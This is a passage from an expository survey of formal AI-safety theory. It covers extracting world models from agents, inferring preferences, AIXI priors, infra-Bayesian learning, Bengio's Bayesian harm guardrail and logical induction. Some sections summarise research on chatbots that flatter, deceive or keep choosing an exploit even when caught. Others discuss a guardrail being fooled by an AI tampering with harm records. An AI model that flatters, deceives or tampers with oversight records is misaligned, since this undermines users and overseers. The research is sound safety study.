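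That reply is strong for agents that can commit to a plan covering all the choices they will face. But it does not specify the weights, so two agents with the same preferences could act differently. It also does not show that training produces such planners. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that current AI agents do not satisfy the standard rationality axioms, and that a policy reveals only an agent's top choice, not its ranking of the rest. A guarantee that assumes a utility function therefore needs evidence that the system in question has one.

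### Reading a world-model from an agent's choices

An observer can learn something about an agent's beliefs by assuming only that it is competent. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose output has been rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still sends the signal for heat, which now turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need to know which mechanism does what.

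*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. A causal model gives the probabilities of events and how they change under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, but making smoke with a machine does not cause a fire. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the environment's variables and the agent's utility function, that no single decision is best in every environment, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. It also assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force and chooses well under every "local" intervention, such as fixing a variable or flipping it, under every random mixture of these, and when some of its inputs are hidden.

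Suppose a drone cannot see whether a garden is flooded. Landing is worth +1 if the garden is dry and −2 if it is flooded, and flying home is worth 0. Let t be the chance of a flood when someone makes it rain. An observer tells the drone that with probability q it will rain, and that otherwise someone will keep the garden dry. The expected utility of landing is

q(1 − 3t) + (1 − q) = 1 − 3tq,

so the drone should land while q is below 1/(3t) and fly home above it. If it switches at q = 0.556, then t = 0.6. A similar test, with the rain held off, might give a flood chance of 0.1. The difference shows that rain causes floods, and the observer has learned this without seeing either.

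Richens and Everitt prove that repeating this trick recovers the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, which have probability zero under any smooth distribution of environments. If the agent's choices fall short of the best by up to δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. In the example, a δ of 0.1 would let the drone switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.611, which puts t between 0.55 and 0.67. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

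The theorem does not show how the agent stores this information or whether it plans with it, since an enormous lookup table of correct answers would pass the same tests. It also makes the very strong assumption that the agent is competent under every local intervention, although agents that handle fewer changes should still reveal part of the model. The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, which excludes most work that agents do. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), appears from its title to remove that restriction.

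The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that do act on their environment, and varies the goals instead of the environment. It assumes finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, with fixed transition probabilities. The agent can pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and on each it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

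√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a fixed δ, the error shrinks as O(1/√n). If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error in estimating a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1 for goals with 101 sub-goals and at most 0.01 for goals with 10,001.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, a drone must attempt the same manoeuvre 100 times. It achieves its goal if it first shows a red light and then succeeds at most k times, or first shows a green light and then succeeds more than k times. As k increases, a competent drone switches from green to red at a value close to the number of successes it should expect, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of the manoeuvre's success rate. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that their policies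 may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could extract world-models from capable agents and use them to check plans. But the error bound is weak for rare events. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, even with a perfect agent, the bound falls to one in a million only for goals with about two million sub-goals. An extracted model could therefore miss the rare accidents that a one-in-a-million guarantee needs to cover.

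The theorem also recovers the true environment, because a competent agent's choices depend on what the environment is actually like. It therefore doesn't cover a drone that mistakes a highway for a delivery address. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers an agent's own model, right or wrong, if the agent acts competently by that model's standards. This version comes closer to defining belief. *General agents contain world models* leaves open the case of partly hidden environments, which a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses.

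### When neither the goal nor the belief is known

Both extraction theorems require the observer to know the agent's goal. If a drone sets a pizza down on a highway, an observer who doesn't know its goal can't tell whether it was trying to deliver the pizza using a bad map, or had an accurate map and meant to leave the pizza there.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this ambiguity in people. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, such as the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore leaves every reward function possible, so watching the person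 in more environments does not help. Whatever a helper does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

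- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person wants exactly the actions they take, and always takes the most rewarding one.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the least rewarding one.

A sensible account has to describe real desires and real biases, so it is probably longer. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives another account of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. The basic ambiguity exists in any programming language, but these claims about length depend on which language is used, so Armstrong and Mindermann state them for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined exactly.

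Inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires assumptions about how they plan, which behaviour alone cannot justify. The off-switch game, for example, assumes that the human usually makes the right choice. For an AI system, researchers also have other evidence, such as its training record and the numbers inside its network.

### When two minds must share concepts

A specification may use the word "road", but even an accurate model recovered from an AI system may divide the world into variables that match no human word. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation between two models' variables must exist. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with their own hidden ("latent") variables. A variable mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known,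 so it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine its value.

Their first theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. A redundant variable can be read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so it contains only information that the two share, and a mediating variable contains all of that information. A natural latent is a variable that is both mediating and redundant. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent for two distant regions, because it can be measured in either region and, once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other.

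Suppose Alice's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating variables Bob might use will determine Alice's variable if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" part follows because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so each of them must determine Alice's. If the conditions hold with small errors, Bob's variables still determine Alice's with small error.

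"Road" is usually not a natural latent, because it does not account for everything that two photographs of a street share, such as the weather and the parked cars. The first theorem still applies. If either photograph alone determines whether there is a road, then any AI model that accounts for everything the photographs share also determines it. The theorem gives no method for finding the translation, and it assumes that the person and the AI system make the same predictions about the photographs. A concept such as "harm", which may depend on facts that no single observation reveals, need not be redundant.

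Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, deals with many concepts at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares it to organising notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched low. Suppose a 100-page notebook on fluid mechanics and an 80-page one on population dynamics both include the same 30 pages on differential equations. Moving those pages into a third notebook with both tags reduces the text fetched for both questions from 180 pages to 150, without increasing the amount fetched for either one alone. A single combined volume would also have 150 pages, but the clerk would have to fetch all of them even for one question.

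In the mathematical version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy (average information) replaces pages. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the variables fetched contain no more information than the answers do. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations agree in a specific sense. For any set of questions, the variable for that set and the variables for all larger sets that include it form a bundle, and the corresponding bundles in the two condensations determine each other. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with one shared variable.

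Perfection requires a single observation to reveal every variable that contributes to it, which is rare in real data. The summary's example has 36 points in four clusters, and one point gives only a fair estimate of its cluster's centre. Eisenstat's theorem for imperfect cases allows information to leak into neighbouring concepts, so the translation is less exact.

### How much behaviour an observer needs

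The extraction theorem of Richens and Everitt assumes unlimited exact answers about what the agent would do. Levine listed the finite version as an open problem in September 2026. In this version, each experiment shows only one action, sampled from the agent's policy. The problem is to find how many experiments are needed to determine the causal graph and its probabilities to within a chosen error η, and how that number depends on δ.

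The drone example illustrates the difficulty. The original proof estimates a switch-point by trying random values of q and counting how often the agent chooses each action. About 2,500 trials bring the typical error down to 0.01 if the agent is perfect, but no number of trials removes the uncertainty that δ creates when it is imperfect. Errors also accumulate, because the proof uses the probabilities it has already found to calculate those further back in the causal chain. The proof also considers each variable under every setting of the others, which means more than ten million combinations for 20 yes-or-no variables. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

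## Learning in a world larger than the learner

A capable agent will have to learn most of its world-model from experience. The theoretical ideal is to consider every possible model, give simpler ones more weight at the start, and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Researchers have proved strong theorems about this ideal, but no physical machine can carry it out. A real learner considers only some of the possible models, and the true one may not be among them.

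### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print a sequence of bits, and a program ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^−ℓ. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data, then predicts whichever next bit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

Suppose a program K bits long generates the data. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least that much. The total weight starts at no more than one and never falls below 2^−K, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even on an infinite sequence.

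The length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, on a choice of universal Turing machine). This matters little for prediction, because if a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, changing the language adds at most 500 errors to the bound.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea to an agent. Its hypotheses are computable environments ν that respond to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI combines them into a mixture, ξ = Σ w_ν ν, with every weight positive. It then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in ξ. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the rewards from its own policy converges to the truth, but the theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes.

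Neither ideal can run on a computer. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. AIXI is therefore not one of its own hypotheses, and none of them represents its computation as a physical process in the world. Its definition also assumes immediate access to the output of every program, whereas real reasoners are uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't finished.

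### How much depends on the prior

The choice of language matters much more for AIXI than for the predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as pressing the same button forever. They did this by adding an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

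Suppose this "dogmatic" environment has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005. After rescaling, AIXI is 99% sure that deviating means zero reward forever. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI keeps pressing the button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from pressing it. It never discovers its mistake, because the two environments make identical predictions until it deviates.

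AIXI can fail to explore even when the true environment is always among its hypotheses and it predicts the results of its own actions perfectly. With a prior that keeps it from exploring, its average performance over all environments, weighted by the original prior, can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible. An earlier theorem showed that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from acting at all.

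Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Extra exploration can remove the dependence on the prior in the long run, but it requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but a learner allows only two hypotheses, a 40% or a 70% chance of heads, and starts with equal confidence in each. One head and one tail multiply the odds in favour of 40% by

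(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.143.

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are 1.143⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1. The learner is 99.9% sure of something false, and after another 100 such tosses the odds are about 630,000 to 1.

In general, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis, so the learner settles on 40%. The best available hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. The learner will pay 55p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, because it values the ticket at 60p. The ticket is worth 50p, so the learner loses 5p per toss on average, or £50 over a thousand tosses. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and more data only makes it more confident in the 40% hypothesis.

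Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that false assumptions of this kind explain why chatbots flatter users, make things up and deceive people. In their model of flattery, a chatbot can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. The chatbot assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose the true probability of approval is 60% for agreeing and 90% for correcting. A chatbot that always agrees receives 60% approval, infers that correcting would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. Xu and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for honesty to be the only behaviour that can persist: correcting must win approval more than half the time, and agreeing less than half the time.

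The proof is sound, but the trap depends on the assumption that the two probabilities sum to one. A chatbot that estimated them separately would have no reason to infer 40%. Even with that assumption, the chatbot in this example must agree more than 80% of the time to get trapped, because otherwise the 90% approval for corrections pulls θ below one half. The paper's comparison also overstates the role of misspecification, because its "correctly specified" agent already knows both probabilities. An agent that had the truth among its hypotheses but never tried correcting anyone could also get stuck.

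Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models. In the first experiment, each model saw its last ten choices and rewards and chose to agree or correct. As predicted, models switched most often when both choices usually went unrewarded. But a model that repeated a choice after a reward and switched after going unrewarded would show the same pattern, whatever it believed about θ.

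In the second experiment in *Epistemic Traps*, models chose between a safe action and a risky exploit, and some kept choosing the exploit even when they were certain to be caught. The researchers had instructed those models to estimate the risk at below 10% and told them "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Their choices are evidence that models follow instructions, but not that training gives them such beliefs. The paper therefore shows that misspecification could cause these failures but provides little evidence that it does.

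### Agents that must predict each other

Realizability is harder to satisfy when the world contains other learners. If two agents each learn to predict the other, each needs the other's policy among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. A 1993 theorem states that if agents in an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth and each acts optimally given its beliefs, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy if the others kept theirs.

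*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the policy that never defects first. The best response to any prior over these policies has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this, because the best response may no longer be in the set. If the best responses are added too, the players need best responses to those, and so on.

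Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false, but if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the rules allow a random answer.

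The class of programs with access to a reflective oracle includes every computable policy and the best responses to priors over that class. Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is "limit computable", which means a computer can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers but cannot determine when a guess is close enough.

If the agents must also learn how their environment works, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they converge to equilibrium, since an agent trying to avoid irreversible mistakes may explore too little. Leike and colleagues showed that agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows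 that a class of this kind also contains the Thompson-sampling strategies, so the agents can assign positive probability to each other's actual behaviour. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

These results remove a logical obstacle to agents that model one another, but they fall far short of a safety guarantee. They do not bound how long convergence takes or what happens before it, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma example, both players may defect forever.

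### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, which weakens the realizability assumption. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest value.

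For the coin, a single hypothesis could be that the chance of heads is between 40% and 70%, a range that includes the true chance. In the worst case, a ticket that pays £1 on tails is worth 30p, so the learner refuses to pay 55p for it and avoids the loss. It would also refuse to pay 45p, which would have been a good deal.

An agent can hold many such hypotheses and learn which ones fit. Realizability then requires only that one of these sets contain the truth, and a hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that give a lower limit on how well one recommended action will turn out in each state and predict nothing about the other actions. Regret in this setting is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the true hypothesis guarantees. If that guarantee is an average reward of 0.8 per round, and total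 regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's average reward will approach at least 0.8, even if an opponent controls everything the hypothesis leaves open.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan when new evidence arrives. Suppose a drone has two models of a customer and cannot randomise:

- In model A, the customer signals half the time. Landing after a signal is worth 0. If there is no signal, the drone leaves the box at a depot, which is worth 1.
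- In model B, the customer always signals, and landing is worth 1.

In both models, flying home after a signal is worth 0.4. Before take-off, the plan to land after a signal is worth at least 0.5 (the value in A), and the plan to fly home instead is worth at least 0.4 (the value in B), so landing is the better plan. But if the drone sees a signal and simply updates each model, the worst case for landing becomes 0, so it flies home.

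The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal. For each model, it records how probable the observation was and how much value lay in the possibilities that did not happen. In model A, landing is still worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and flying home 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, while in model B they are worth 1 and 0.4. The worst cases are again 0.5 for landing and 0.4 for flying home, so the drone lands as planned.

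Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent of this kind. In one test, agents repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities. The table gives results for agents that always chose the arm they rated highest.

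| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a bad prior, but no better than one with a good prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. Every agent's hypotheses included the true world, so the experiment tests robustness to a bad prior, not the failure of realizability that motivates the theory.

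Another test shows how little such an agent may learn. One arm's chance of paying out could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and the other's could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm and would have done so even if the first had kept paying more. This choice is sensible if an opponent sets the odds but wasteful otherwise. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

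Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes and problems whose state does not change, and that its regret still grows linearly. Extending it to neural networks and long tasks remains an open problem. ARIA, which wants to use imprecise probability in its world-models, helped fund the 2025 work on regret bounds.

### A cautious bound on harm

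*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar caution to ordinary Bayesian beliefs. It proposes a guardrail that estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail uses the worst case over only the plausible theories. Averaging over theories could hide a harm that the true theory predicts but most others don't, and taking the worst case over all theories would block nearly everything.

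It ranks theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories started with equal probability and now have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under these theories, the chance of harm from some action is 0.1%, 1% and 20%, respectively. With α = 0.05, all three count as plausible, so the bound is the highest estimate, 20%, compared with a probability-weighted average of about 2.4%.

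The main theorem assumes that the true theory has a positive prior probability P* and that α < δP*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's bound for any proposed action. In the example, P* is one third, so the guarantee holds with probability about 85%. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that this posterior probability ever falls below δP* is therefore at most δ. The theory remains in the set as long as its posterior probability stays above that level. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

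The bound is cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior of 2^−100, a guarantee with δ of one in a million needs α below about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. Nearly every theory that the data do not flatly contradict then stays in the set, and some of these will predict harm from almost any action. If the data are independent, another of the paper's theorems allows a less cautious bound, but only after an unknown number of observations.

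Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten arms, in which a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was near one. At values in between, it did about as well as one that averaged over the hypotheses. The game had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee would have required α below 0.00005.

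The test satisfied the assumption that the truth has positive prior probability, but the biased-coin learner does not. Suppose heads counts as harm and α is 0.01. After 100 tosses, the 70% hypothesis has a posterior probability of only 0.13% and drops out of the set. The guardrail's upper bound on the chance of harm is then 40%, but the true chance is 50%. A smaller α would delay this error but not prevent it.

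Even if the set of theories includes the true one, the data may not distinguish harm from the recording of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the recording system works. For small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories with high probability until the recording system first fails. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

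### The Scientist AI programme

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* leaves open how to compute the posteriors, how to search for the most worrying plausible theory, and how to allow for errors in a neural network that approximates both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the bound, proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own.

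*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the probability of harm too much.

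The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

Training finds accurate predictors even though they are extremely rare among random ones, so rarity alone would not be reassuring. The theorem therefore compares predictors with equal loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training directly favours those errors. The safety claim depends on these two arguments, since the inequality itself follows almost directly from the definitions.

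The 2026 theory still requires a correct model of the world to be among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues justify this assumption much as Solomonoff might have, by allowing programs of any length and giving shorter ones higher probability. They also measure danger by the ideal posterior given the available data rather than by the true probabilities. If the data do not reveal some hazard, a predictor could match that posterior perfectly and still let a harmful action through. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

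## Reasoning about unproved statements and about one's own proofs

Standard probability theory, like AIXI, does not allow uncertainty about unfinished calculations. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, the statement that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so by the laws of probability it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is something else, the statement has probability 0. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, which the theory rules out.

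This is an example of logical uncertainty, in which logic already determines whether a statement is true but the reasoner has not yet worked out the answer. Unlike the result of a hidden coin toss, the digit can be found by calculation alone. Logic also determines what a known program will do on a known input, so someone who has the full code of an AI system but has not run it is in the same position. The same is true of the failure rate of a fixed network on a fixed distribution of inputs, which some researchers try to estimate heuristically instead of proving a bound.

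One standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who has not, so avoiding every such set of bets would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a reasoner avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers with limited computing time.

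### Logical induction

The setting has two processes that run day by day. One slowly publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The other is the reasoner, which posts prices between $0 and $1 for sentences of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 10% probability of being true.

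A trader is a program that chooses a strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices, and the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay below some fixed limit under all these assignments, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

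A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or disprove either one. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

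Each day's prices must allow for trades that depend on those prices, which is possible because the trades vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, so that it buys below 70 cents, sells above, and does nothing at exactly 70 cents. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices at which the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot gain whichever sentences turn out to be true. A computer can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all time.

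To deal with all traders at once, the algorithm lists every polynomial-time trader, makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and adds up their trades, weighting the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The budgets and weights keep the total possible loss finite. If any trader could exploit the market, this combined trader would exploit it too. But the algorithm sets prices that prevent the combined trader from ever gaining more than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

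Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that a good reasoner might have under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and proved that ten others follow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if the prices did not reflect a pattern that an efficient program could find, some trader would profit from it.

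For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. The price on day n of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" tends to $1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. If the price kept dropping to 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, gain 10 cents and repeat. Similarly, the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" tends to 10 cents for a sequence of distant digits that no efficient method can predict. In the long run, the prices of all sentences converge to a consistent probability distribution, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

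A logical inductor can also assign sensible prices to sentences about its own prices. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". A price below 80 cents would make the sentence true and therefore underpriced, while a price of 80 cents or more would make it false and therefore overpriced. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on.

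One property on the list is incompatible with the others. A computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit cannot also become certain of every true statement of the form "for every number x, …" as it sees more examples.

### What logical induction lacks

These theorems are asymptotic and give no date by which the prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can supply such a date for every theorem, because such a function would let a computer decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible. The criterion also barely constrains early prices, since a finite number of bad days cannot produce unlimited losses. It therefore doesn't support a safety argument that needs a reliable probability on a particular day.

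The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries lists of prices one by one and checks each list against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences being traded. For 100 sentences, there are 2^100 assignments, about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which is equally impractical but has the same basic design as useful methods that combine many simple predictors. They leave open whether a practical version, with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices, would work well.

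A logical inductor does not decide what to do or which sentences to think about next. Building an agent on top of it is difficult because a decision involves comparing actions, and a deterministic agent takes only one of them. If the agent's program outputs "land", then the sentence "the program outputs 'fly home'" is logically false, and the probability the inductor assigns to it tends to zero. The theorems do not guarantee sensible beliefs about what would follow if such a sentence were true.

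*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes further problems for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for commitments. The inductor also has prices for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing all those prices would be much longer than any of the priced sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that addresses the length problem, but Demski and colleagues still have only conjectures about what a full solution requires.

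### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

An agent that relies on proofs faces a different problem when it reasons about itself. PA can express statements about its own proofs, because a number can encode a proof. Levine writes □φ for the arithmetic sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". A PA proof can use □φ as a step, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a claim, made from outside the system, that such a proof exists.

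Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. Likewise, no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

Löb's theorem is more general:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. PA can prove this sentence only if it can already prove φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥.

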